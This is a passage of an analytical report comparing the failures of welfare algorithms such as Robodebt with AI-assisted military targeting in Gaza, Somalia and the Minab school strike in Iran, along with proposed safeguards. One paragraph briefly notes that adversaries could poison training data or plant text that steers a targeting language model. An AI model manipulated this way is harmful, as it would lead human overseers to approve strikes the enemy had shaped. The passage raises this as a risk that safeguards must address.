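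Human Rights Watch (2024) is more cautious, and criticises the data more than the speed of review. It found that four digital tools, including Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?, rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them risks violations. More time for review would not fix this if analysts checked a suggestion against the same phone records that had produced it. A finding of risk suits the evidence better than a finding of violation, because nobody outside the army has seen a target file with its review history.

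Ben Daniel objects more broadly that the laws of war apply to attacks one at a time and so don't account for the combined effect of thousands of them. This is true of the proportionality test but less so of the duty to take precautions, which on Wolf's reading also covers the choice of a threshold. A lawyer could examine the decision to lower Lavender's threshold as a single act with foreseeable consequences, if the army had kept a record of who made it and why.

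### Point by point with the welfare cases

The Gaza accounts closely resemble Robodebt and the Dutch scandal in places, but the evidence is stronger for the welfare cases, where inquiries with legal powers established most of the facts. The table compares the welfare cases with the Gaza accounts and marks the evidence for each claim.

| Point | Welfare record | Reported practice in Gaza | Basis for the Gaza claim |
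|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Robodebt managers pressed for completed reviews; no finding of individual quotas | Superiors shouted for more targets; staff felt judged by output | Testimony, plus a press account of Netanyahu's demand; official statements confirm only the pace |
| Missing reasons | Dutch officials did not know why the model had selected a file | Officers did not have to learn why Lavender had chosen a person | Testimony alone; the IDF says analysts examine each target |
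| Default after a flag | An unanswered Robodebt letter led to a debt | A flagged man became a target if he was male and the expected civilian deaths were within the limit | Testimony alone; the IDF denies it |
| Looser criteria for more cases | Robodebt dropped the employer check and moved from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week | Officers lowered the threshold on slow days | One officer's testimony; footage of Colonel Yoav's lecture confirms that staff set a threshold |
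| A fixed number in place of judgement | Dutch staff presumed gross negligence above set amounts | The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Testimony alone; the IDF denies it |

The Gaza testimony goes further than the welfare findings on production pressure, because officers describe feeling it themselves. But it is less well supported, since the Royal Commission could read what managers had written to each other and no comparable Israeli documents are public.

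Dutch officials did not know why the model had flagged an application but could investigate it themselves. Lavender's users reportedly had no duty to open the raw intelligence, and it is unclear how easily they could have. Their position was closer to that of Robodebt officers, who could not check results against the file, according to a Centrelink worker in 2017. The department denied the worker's allegations but then introduced a manual check. This is a reason for some scepticism about official denials, but it is not evidence that the Israeli officers are right.

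In the Dutch case the "all or nothing" rule did more damage than the scoring model, and the Gaza testimony suggests something similar. If 100 strikes on homes each killed the flagged man and 15 civilians, and one flagged man in ten was not a militant, the strikes would kill 90 militants and 1,510 other people. Perfect identification would prevent ten of the strikes and save 160 people. The other 1,350 would still die because the army chose to bomb junior militants at home and was willing to accept that many civilian deaths. Not every strike would have reached the limit, and the limit changed during the war, but a better Lavender or a slower reviewer would have left most of this harm in place.

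People on a target list cannot appeal or sue as benefit recipients did, so any correction depends on the army's own investigations. According to TRT Haber's summary of Ben Daniel's article, the army had examined about 150 cases by August 2026, out of tens of thousands of strikes, and no senior officer had stood trial. The summary also includes the claim that the army recorded everyone it killed on the algorithm's suggestion as a terrorist. If so, the army's records would show almost no mistakes, however many it had made.

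## Records of United States targeting with Maven, from Somalia to the 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles killed more than 150 people at a primary school in the town of Minab. Outsiders know more about this mistake than about any single target that Lavender proposed, and officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation have told reporters what they think went wrong. The command that chose the target used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of software that American forces introduced in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. There is much less evidence from those early years, but it bears on the claim that such systems reduce civilian harm.

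### What Maven does and what people still decide

Project Maven began with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Contractors trained algorithms on drone video and other aerial and satellite images, and the military ran them on live feeds to find people and vehicles. In *Maven's dawn*, an article for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) recounts that Google was the first technology partner and left in 2018 after protests over its involvement. The data analytics company Palantir took over, and its Maven Smart System combines the feeds in one display.

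Maven now does much more than recognise objects. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Military Times reports that it classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans, and that Anthropic's language model Claude, which is part of the system, ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for the language model, scanning and summarising documents. The difference matters for the legal review because a lawyer who gets a summary still has to build the case for a strike, rather than look for faults in a finished justification.

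People still vet targets, give the legal opinion and launch the strikes, and a commander decides. Maven comes between intelligence collection and the later reviews, so much of what the reviewers see has passed through it.

Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeated. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures measure how well the software finds objects in images, so they have little bearing on buildings that people put on a target list years ago, such as the Minab school.

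### Somalia before and after December 2017

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi at Barisha, Syria, with most of their surveillance trained on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of the article published by The Intercept, reports that the men in the vehicle were labourers going home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, a father of five named Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was in it.

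Airwars and The Intercept looked for a wider effect in Somalia, where Maven arrived at Baledogle, an air base used by American special forces. They compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven arrived with those from the two years after, taking the arrival date from the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of their article, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), except for the last row, which is calculated from the first two.

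| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for the other 19. Chance alone could explain the rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine.

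Looser rules for strikes are also an obvious rival explanation. In March 2017 President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that commanders could then attack anyone they considered a member of the armed group al-Shabab, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States, and that fewer agencies had to vet an attack. Strikes surged from April, eight months before Maven arrived. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports on a separate study of 884 air operations in those four countries, which also linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and the level of harm commanders may accept.

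Those eight months fall in the "before" period, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the old rules from the new ones. Comparing only the strikes after March 2017, before and after Maven, would be a sharper test but would leave even fewer cases. Researchers may also have become better at finding victims. Amnesty International's investigation, which found 14 civilian deaths in five strikes, came out in 2019, during the "after" period.

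Maven could still have contributed to the increase in strikes, for instance by finding more vehicles and people for commanders to target. Outsiders cannot check, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The Intercept's article acknowledges that other factors played a part and that firm conclusions about AI's role are "nigh impossible". The figures support its more modest claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. Maven may still have reduced it, since even more people might have died under the looser rules without the software.

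US Africa Command, which runs the strikes, counts so few civilian deaths that its figures show almost no rise. In early 2019 its press releases on individual strikes said in nearly identical words that no civilians had been hurt. It has since revised some findings but confirms only six civilian deaths in Somalia, whereas Airwars estimates up to 170, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, which relays a Guardian investigation.

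Part of the gap comes from the standard of proof, because the command accepts responsibility only if the evidence shows that its strike more likely than not caused the harm. By that standard, it declined to link its strikes near the town of Jamaame in November 2025 to reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* notes that the command did not say whether it had interviewed survivors or relatives. If ten such claims each had a 45 per cent chance of being true, the command would accept responsibility for none of them, although four or five would probably be true.

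### The pace of strikes on Iran

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. That figure is the pace of the strikes, not the time officers had to review each target, because reviewers work in parallel. With 1,000 targets, a hundred people each working eight hours could spend 48 minutes per target.

Staff had also prepared many of the targets long before the war. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, describe a list that the United States has compiled over decades. US Central Command (Centcom), which covers the Middle East, maintains the list, and military lawyers scrutinise it. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers check again that the listed targets are legitimate.

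The pace matters more for targets that software finds during the fighting, but public accounts do not show how many of those there were. Military Times reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, while The Decoder reports that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets. "Suggested" could mean finding a new target or picking an old one from the list, as apparently happened with the Minab school.

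Maven's effect on preparation is better documented. People involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that drawing up lists of proposed targets, including judging how each one served the aims of the operation, took staff hours in past conflicts. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes. Such comparisons measure the time saved but omit what people may notice when they spend an hour preparing a file by hand, such as a playground in the photograph.

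Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus.

### The strike on the school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds. The Los Angeles Times puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century by child casualties. The most detailed count comes from the general prosecutor in Minab, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). In early April he listed 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. Other totals attributed to Iranian and United Nations officials run from 168 to more than 175.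 Airwars has documented the names and ages of the dead, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, so part of the count does not depend on the Iranian state.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, less than 100 yards from a naval installation that was still there. Amnesty International concluded from satellite images that a wall between the two was built between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for play and assembly. The school had a website, used social media and appeared in Iranian business listings.

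American records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it, The Decoder reports. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but no one corrected the entry.

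The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall had been up for at least two years. The imagery's age therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Either it was too poor to show the wall or nobody looked at it closely enough.

The Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list for the first day. Staff entered the school site into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended first-day targets. The site then went through the usual reviews. A reviewer who had only an old picture and the database entry would have had little reason to doubt either, according to Albergotti's sources.

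Two further checks might have caught the mistake. The first was target vetting, which tests the underlying intelligence and is optional under American doctrine. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The second check was a review by specialists in civilian harm, but the officials said that no such specialist had looked at the site.

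### What the official investigations have found

By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had concluded that the United States was responsible for the strike on an Iranian elementary school, according to officials quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* reports that the inquiry traced the error to coordinates Centcom officers had generated from outdated defence intelligence. Some Pentagon staff had known within hours that the missiles were American.

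The Los Angeles Times published a fuller account in September, from officials directly involved in the investigation. They described an accumulation of small failures. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets, and the information about the site had gaps. Cuts had removed many civilian-protection staff, and some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven. Some of them expected the system to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why.

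Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed about the data, but added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. If the officials are right, Maven may have worked as Palantir had agreed it would, while its users relied on a check that did not exist. After the strike, Palantir added a function that searches the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. One person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

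These accounts come from unnamed officials describing a report that nobody outside government has read. The officials worked on the investigation, so they are better placed than most anonymous sources, and much of what they said about the site matches commercial satellite images. Their judgement that people relied too much on AI is harder to check because they have not said which decisions that reliance affected.

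In September, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion: the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and the failure went beyond negligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. It said the same of another strike that day, which killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd. The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard of proof than a criminal court would need.

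The American government has not accepted responsibility. Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame, and in June he said "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters in May that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, had called the investigation complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. The satellite images of a wall and separate entrances count against treating the school as part of the base, although the base itself would still have been a possible target.

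Lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that Centcom has held it since, according to KEYT. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections of 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress had drafted provisions to force its release, but there was no sign of the report by early December.

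### Old data or too little time

Soon after the strike, former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that people, not AI, were to blame. They thought analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to get that information into the database. Albergotti concluded that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than people. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, similarly told Military Times that it was almost certainly a strike on given coordinates, next to a military site, using data that nobody had updated.

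The later accounts from the investigation support the point about the data, but they also list overreliance on Maven among the causes, which weakens the claim that AI played no part. Albergotti's sources spoke in March, when much less was known.

The claim that better AI would have caught the error has had one rough test. In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI gave AI models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, one of which showed children in a playground, and asked them to mark or list military targets. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of the standard runs, and *Цивилни, линейки и училища са военни цели* reports that it did so more often than any other model. Anthropic replied that the test concerned Claude's image recognition and did not measure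 its competence or role in real military operations.

The test shows that a current picture and a capable model are not enough. But the instruction to find military targets may have pushed the models towards finding them, and the models did not search the internet for the school's name. Software that checks every listed site against maps, business listings and newer images, and reports only contradictions, has a different and probably easier task. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for such a check.

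*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* criticizes the Pentagon for speeding up the path from data to strike without a rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the outdated intelligence itself as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting career field had withered over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

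The order for a rapid assault cannot explain why the entry stayed wrong from 2019 to 2026. Staff reviewed the building more than once in those years without correcting the entry, so more time for the same kind of review would probably have failed again. The order does affect how excusable the failure was, but the school was a fixed site and the United States chose when to start the war. If a web search and a look at a recent image took 15 minutes per target, checking all 1,000 targets would have taken 250 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 31 people. That seems feasible even under the compressed schedule, if somebody had required it.

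### Where Robodebt went wrong in the same way

Under Robodebt, too, the error was usually in place before an official opened the file, because income averaging had already produced the debt. An officer who repeated the calculation would have got the same wrong answer. In Minab, a reviewer who checked the coordinates against the database would have found that they matched the facility listed there. Such checks only compare the flag with the record that produced it.

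The information that would have corrected the error was also available in both cases. Deanna Amato's former employer answered the Australian department within a week of being contacted. The American government already had the analyst's note. Officials needed to be required to use such sources, as Australian compliance officers were until 2015. The nearest American equivalent, target vetting, was optional.

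Robodebt's mistake was in a rule, however, so it recurred wherever earnings were uneven. An auditor who compared a few dozen averaged debts with payslips would have found it. The Minab entry was a single wrong record, which a spot check could easily have missed. If five of 1,000 listed targets had changed use, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 59% of the time. To catch errors of this kind, a person or a program has to check every entry. There is a good case for using software to do this, as long as people know which checks it performs.

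### Cuts to the staff who prevent civilian harm

The Biden administration had built up the Pentagon's capacity to prevent civilian harm after an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians. Specialists mapped the civilian surroundings of targets, assessed whether non-combatants were present and suggested less dangerous ways to attack. Their reviews were never mandatory, but officials told the Los Angeles Times that they had become routine.

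Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, dismantled most of these units. People with direct knowledge said he cut the teams' combined headcount by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, and Centcom's team from 10 people to one. The officials blamed the lack of a review in Minab on these cuts and on a decision not to involve the specialists in planning. Rehiring the specialists would therefore not be enough if planners could still leave them out.

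Hegseth's critics in Congress see the cuts as part of a wider retreat from legal restraint. An impeachment resolution that the Republican representative Thomas Massie introduced in September, which DeCamp quotes, accuses Hegseth of trying to repeal Congress's civilian-protection requirements and of removing the most senior military lawyers. These are accusations by political opponents of the war, but the staff cuts the resolution cites match what the officials described. Military Times reports that in March Hegseth's deputy made Maven an official Pentagon programme and told all branches of the armed forces to adopt it by September.

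The remaining member of Centcom's team could not have filled the gap alone. At half an hour each, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 12 working weeks for one person and a little over six working days for ten. Even the old team would have had to start well before the final days of February, or look only at the targets closest to homes and schools.

Centcom says it is working to better prevent civilian harm, and in October it held a symposium on the subject with technical experts and some allies. The officials could not say whether a review by the specialists would have raised doubts about the school, but that review was the only step whose main purpose was to find out who lived, worked or studied near a target.

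## Arguments for and against applying the welfare lessons to targeting

Robodebt's designers dropped the employer check, and the planners of the Iran campaign could leave out the civilian-harm specialists. No published study seems to compare welfare automation with target generation, so any lesson from such resemblances is an inference from two separate bodies of evidence.

The closest published comparison concerns criminal justice. American courts and police use algorithms to predict how dangerous particular people and places are. Deeks (2018), in *Predicting Enemies*, expected armed forces to adopt similar tools and urged them to learn from the disputes courts and police had already faced over transparency, reliability and lawful use. She also warned of a "double black box", in which operations that outsiders can hardly oversee rely on predictions that nobody can easily explain. An article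 in War on the Rocks argues from civilian AI in general that automation can make failures rarer but more serious.

Even two welfare systems can be hard to compare. According to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, the popular parallel between Robodebt and Australia's aged-care tool "doesn't quite work". A benefits office and a military headquarters differ much more than two welfare systems do, and only some of the welfare lessons may apply to targeting.

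### Quotas and the reviewer's time

A quota has the same effect whatever the reviewer is approving, because anyone whose superiors count approvals loses time by refusing. In the European policy paper *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that rewarding people for the number of targets they deliver, with few consequences for errors, discourages them from using the control they formally have. They cite a reported goal for Maven of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which 20 people could meet if each made one every 72 seconds.

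Software could in principle give reviewers more time. Kahn writes that "in a perfect world" it would take over technical detail and leave people free to concentrate on matters such as legal compliance. Robodebt's managers, however, used the time automation saved to send more letters.

A commander has one reason for accuracy that Robodebt's managers lacked. A false debt could still bring in money, but a strike on the wrong house uses up a weapon for no military gain. One Israeli officer told +972 that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped mainly to save munitions. A large enemy force can also justify a long target list, whereas the Australian government set the number of reviews in its budget before anyone knew how many people had been overpaid.

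The cost of munitions is a weak safeguard when bombs are plentiful, or when nobody finds out that the target was wrong. It also limits the number of strikes more than it improves the choice of targets. An army short of missiles may skip its least important targets, which are not necessarily the ones it is least sure of.

### What happens to an unresolved case

The best reason to treat doubt differently in war is that people may die the same day if an analyst wrongly clears a rocket crew, whereas the state loses some money if an official wrongly clears a claimant.

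Suppose a correct strike prevents an amount of harm B, a wrong strike causes an amount of harm C, and p is the probability that the target is what the analyst thinks it is. On those terms alone, striking does more good than harm when:

p > C / (B + C)

If a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a correct one prevents, p has to exceed 90 per cent, but if the two harms are equal it only has to exceed 50 per cent. Weaker evidence could therefore justify striking a crew about to fire on a town than striking a junior militant asleep at home. The doubt rule is not a calculation of this kind, but the formula helps to explain why states interpret the rule with some latitude.

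However, the formula only determines how much evidence an attacker needs, and somebody still has to find that evidence. The danger from a rocket crew may lower the standard of proof, but an analyst still needs some evidence against the man he approves as a target. Under Robodebt, the department treated a recipient's silence as a reason to go ahead, and an analyst who approves a name because nothing in the file clears the man is doing the same.

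The Robodebt lesson may apply even more strongly in war, because the flagged person cannot help settle the case. Deanna Amato's debt collapsed soon after the department wrote to the café where she had worked. Intelligence staff cannot write to a suspect's employer, so nobody will look for evidence in his favour unless they do.

### Reviewers who cannot see the reasons

A Dutch benefits official who did not know why the model had selected a family could at least phone the parents. According to an article in Responsible Statecraft, algorithmic targeting prevents commanders, military lawyers and courts from knowing the basis of a decision, although the law assumes that an attacker can state the facts behind it.

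A Dutch air strike shows that the problem can arise without AI. In 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. Munitions stored there exploded, destroying hundreds of buildings and killing an estimated 70 civilians, according to DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). The Dutch had a "red card holder", an officer who could veto a strike. According to Just Security, a commission led by the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager found that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the target and no way to verify what the Americans told them, and that no Dutch military lawyer was there to advise the officer.

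The officer could refuse but had little basis for doing so. But the commission also found that the Netherlands had been aware of the risks, so ignorance does not explain everything.

However, many military reviewers are specialists with their own sources. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* stresses that effective use of these systems depends on skilled personnel and decades of investment. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* rejects the claim that people approve strikes within seconds, saying that analysts verify the intelligence and lawyers review it. It describes the procedure but not how long each step takes in practice. Still, the cadets who could identify aircraft themselves gave up correct answers less often than the civilians who could not.

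The Dutch lesson applies better to flags on people than to flags on military equipment. An analyst with a clear drone image of a vehicle can judge whether it is a rocket launcher without knowing why the software flagged it. If the software flags a man because of his phone contacts, the analyst cannot tell from an image whether he belongs to an armed group.

### Warnings that reach nobody in charge

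Unlike Robodebt, armies have regular ways of learning. They assess the damage after strikes, and their lawyers advise on individual operations. They can also act quickly. Palantir added a search for disqualifying intelligence within months of the Minab strike, whereas the Australian government kept averaging incomes for more than two and a half years after the first fully reasoned tribunal decision against it.

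But Minab was an exceptionally public mistake. An analyst's note from 2019 that might have prevented it had not reached the targeting database by 2026. Feedback in war is also one-sided. If an analyst wrongly rules out a rocket launcher as a target, the army may find out when it fires again, but nobody gets a comparable signal when a civilian is killed as a suspected militant.

After the Hawija strike, Jeanine Hennis, then defence minister, first declined to confirm whether civilians had died and later gave parliament incomplete and incorrect information. The public learned of the deaths only in 2019, from the Dutch news organisations NOS and NRC. When Sorgdrager's commission asked for video of the bombing, officials said it no longer existed. NL Times reports that the footage turned up nearly a decade after the strike.

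In 2017 the Dutch tax administration had also given the data protection authority false information about its use of nationality. Two cases in one country are weak evidence of a general pattern, but they show that a ministry of defence can fail to pass on bad news much as a benefits office can.

### Which way the other differences cut

Military professionalism is a reason to expect fewer failures than in the welfare cases. Robodebt's lawyers advised on the scheme as a whole, and damning draft advice could be left unfinalised, whereas a military legal adviser looks at particular strikes and a commander answers for them. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* insists that commanders, analysts and technicians remain accountable whatever tools they use. However, the Hawija strike shows that a state can leave these safeguards incomplete, and command responsibility has little effect when nobody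 establishes that a strike went wrong.

The comparison with welfare seems weaker when fighters without uniforms try to look like civilians, because an attacker often has to act on less evidence than a benefits office could get from an employer. But deception also makes flags less trustworthy. Küsters and Conradie describe how an adversary could corrupt training data, feed false signals to sensors or plant text that changes a language model's output. The supervisor would then approve a recommendation that the enemy had shaped. Welfare systems faced organised deception too, and the Dutch parliament tightened the rules for everyone after the "Bulgarian fraud".

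Urgency is a good argument against long reviews for only a small part of what software proposes. Speed helps most clearly when the software is warning a force's own side. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports a general's statement that AI cut the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which made crews safer. A pilot who gets a false warning can usually turn away with little harm, so fast warnings do not require equally fast target approval.

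Secrecy makes the welfare lessons more relevant to targeting, because it prevents scrutiny by journalists, tribunals and advocacy groups like those that exposed the welfare schemes. Secrecy has a legitimate purpose in war, since an enemy who knew which signs raised a score could avoid them. Security-cleared inspectors could replace some of the lost scrutiny if a government let them see the files.

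A wrong strike cannot be undone, so checks beforehand matter more than they did in the welfare cases. Australia could refund its Robodebt victims, though not those who had died. According to *Committee Sorgdrager strong conclusions Hawija*, by the peace organisation PAX, the Sorgdrager commission called the eventual Dutch compensation for the Hawija strike "too little, too late".

People on a target list cannot appeal, and an army knows little about whom it killed, so a mistake that nobody catches before the strike may never come to light. Both facts support the same conclusion as the irreversibility of a strike.

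### More time and more verification

Küsters and Conradie propose a minimum period before anyone may act on an AI recommendation. Delay alone would not have helped Amato. The department waited 28 days for her reply, and waiting another month would have led to the same debt because nobody asked the café. Extra time might have helped the parents whom Dutch officials labelled grossly negligent, because the Dutch department had introduced a threshold to get through their requests faster.

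How much a delay harms an army depends on the target. A launcher that stays in place for 20 minutes would escape a rule that delays strikes by 30 minutes, and an enemy who learned of the rule could move every 25 minutes. The same rule would hardly hinder a strike on a building that staff put on a list months ago. Küsters and Conradie argue that urgency did not rule out review in the errors documented in Gaza and Iran. Their argument is persuasive for the strikes on homes at night and on a school, but those cases are a skewed sample because the public rarely hears about a fast strike that stopped an attack.

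A minimum period does not make anyone read the file either, since a target can wait in a queue for half an hour and then get 20 seconds of attention. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until, among other conditions, the speed and scale of military AI systems are within their users' cognitive capacities. This condition addresses the number of flags as well as the time per flag, but a force would have to leave some of its software's output unused.

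Küsters and Conradie acknowledge that a state which accepts such friction alone puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals. They therefore want to pair the rules with international commitments that others can verify. They also argue that errors waste weapons and lose the state support abroad.

Verification at each stage would have dealt with Robodebt's central failure, because an officer would have had to get the employer's figures before the department claimed a debt. It would also have exposed the checkbox that Dutch debt collectors took for proof of fraud. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, criticises the assumption that errors in decision-support systems are harmless because people will correct them later. If staff at every stage assume this, an error can go uncorrected until the strike.

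Real verification takes drones, interpreters and analysts away from other work. A drone that watches one house to confirm who lives there cannot search for launchers elsewhere. The burden could be much greater for a smaller ally, since the Dutch officer in the Hawija case would have needed an independent source of intelligence. An ally could instead withhold consent when a partner will not share its evidence, which would take fewer resources but could reduce the ally's influence in the coalition.

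### Quotas, reasons and recorded refusals

A ban on target quotas would have removed the requirement that Dutch fraud checks pay for themselves and stopped Robodebt from counting completed reviews. Military planners still need numbers to decide how many aircraft and weapons to assign, but they can forecast those numbers without judging analysts by them.

A ban on quotas is hard to enforce when the quota is informal, as it was for the Israeli officer who described superiors shouting for more targets. Headquarters could instead count every properly resolved flag as finished work, whether the analyst approved or refused it. Analysts would then have no reason to prefer approval, though they might still hurry.

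Showing reviewers the reasons for a flag would have helped Dutch officials, who could have investigated a particular doubt instead of demanding every document. It would have made little difference to the officers who handled Amato's debt, because they knew how averaging worked and had instructions to use it.

Küsters and Conradie want targeting systems to show their reasoning in real time, give confidence scores that staff know how to interpret, and avoid presentation that encourages deference. But language models can present wrong answers in fluent, confident prose, and confidence scores can also mislead, as they did in the American target-recognition program. Reasons are most useful when an analyst can check them elsewhere, such as the date of an image or the owner of a phone. Showing these reasons may reveal an informant or an interception method to more people, which intelligence services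 have good grounds to resist.

Recorded refusals would have made it harder for Robodebt's managers to leave staff concerns out of their briefings. In targeting, the analyst would note the reason for each refused flag, which takes a minute or two per file, and the record would go to whoever sets the threshold. Analysts may refuse less often, however, if they expect a superior to question every recorded refusal, so approvals would need a written reason as well. The records would also be evidence if a commander went ahead against an analyst's advice.

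### Audits and reviews after the event

Refusal records are much more informative when combined with a sampled audit, in which a separate team investigates a random selection of flags from scratch. Suppose the team examines 200 flags and finds that 60, or 30 per cent, are false, with a margin of error of about six points. If the analysts had refused only 3 per cent of all flags, they approved about nine-tenths of the false ones, even if every refusal was correct. This comparison can reveal that sign-off is nominal even if no one admits it.

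An audit of this kind would have exposed the flaw in Robodebt's income averaging. But in targeting, checking 200 files at eight hours each would take 40 people one week, and strikes on the sampled targets would have to wait. An army would also have to repeat the audit as the war changed. A good result can lead an army to check less, as Israeli officers said happened after the army sampled Lavender's output.

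Independent review after strikes resembles the tribunal's role in Australia, but the department there could disregard the tribunal's rulings in later cases. A military equivalent would therefore need the power to suspend a system or procedure. It would also need its own access to records, as the Sorgdrager commission's experience with the video shows. The tamper-proof targeting logs that Küsters and Conradie recommend would help with this.

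They also propose that EU states report targeting errors caused wholly or partly by AI to a shared, anonymised database, modelled on aviation safety reporting. They admit that states have strong reasons not to disclose such failures.

The Minab strike shows another weakness in this proposal. Küsters and Conradie wrote in April that Claude had apparently identified the school as a target. According to later accounts, staff entered it under an old classification, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes AI's role as unclear. A government could classify such a strike as a database error and leave it out of the reports. A duty to report every strike that hits the wrong target would avoid disputes over AI's role. But it would also give investigators more cases than they could easily handle, many of them in territory they cannot enter. Officers might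 also put less in writing if they expected outsiders to read it.

### Monitoring the system instead of approving each case

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, rejects more careful approval as the answer. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, he imagines soldiers who have heard that a threat involves a white van and then see one, which may be harmless or full of explosives. The usual argument is that only a person on the spot can weigh the context, such as how the van moves and what is normal in the area. Santoro replies that if those cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can build them into a model. If the situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, he sees no reason to expect a tired operator under pressure to do better.

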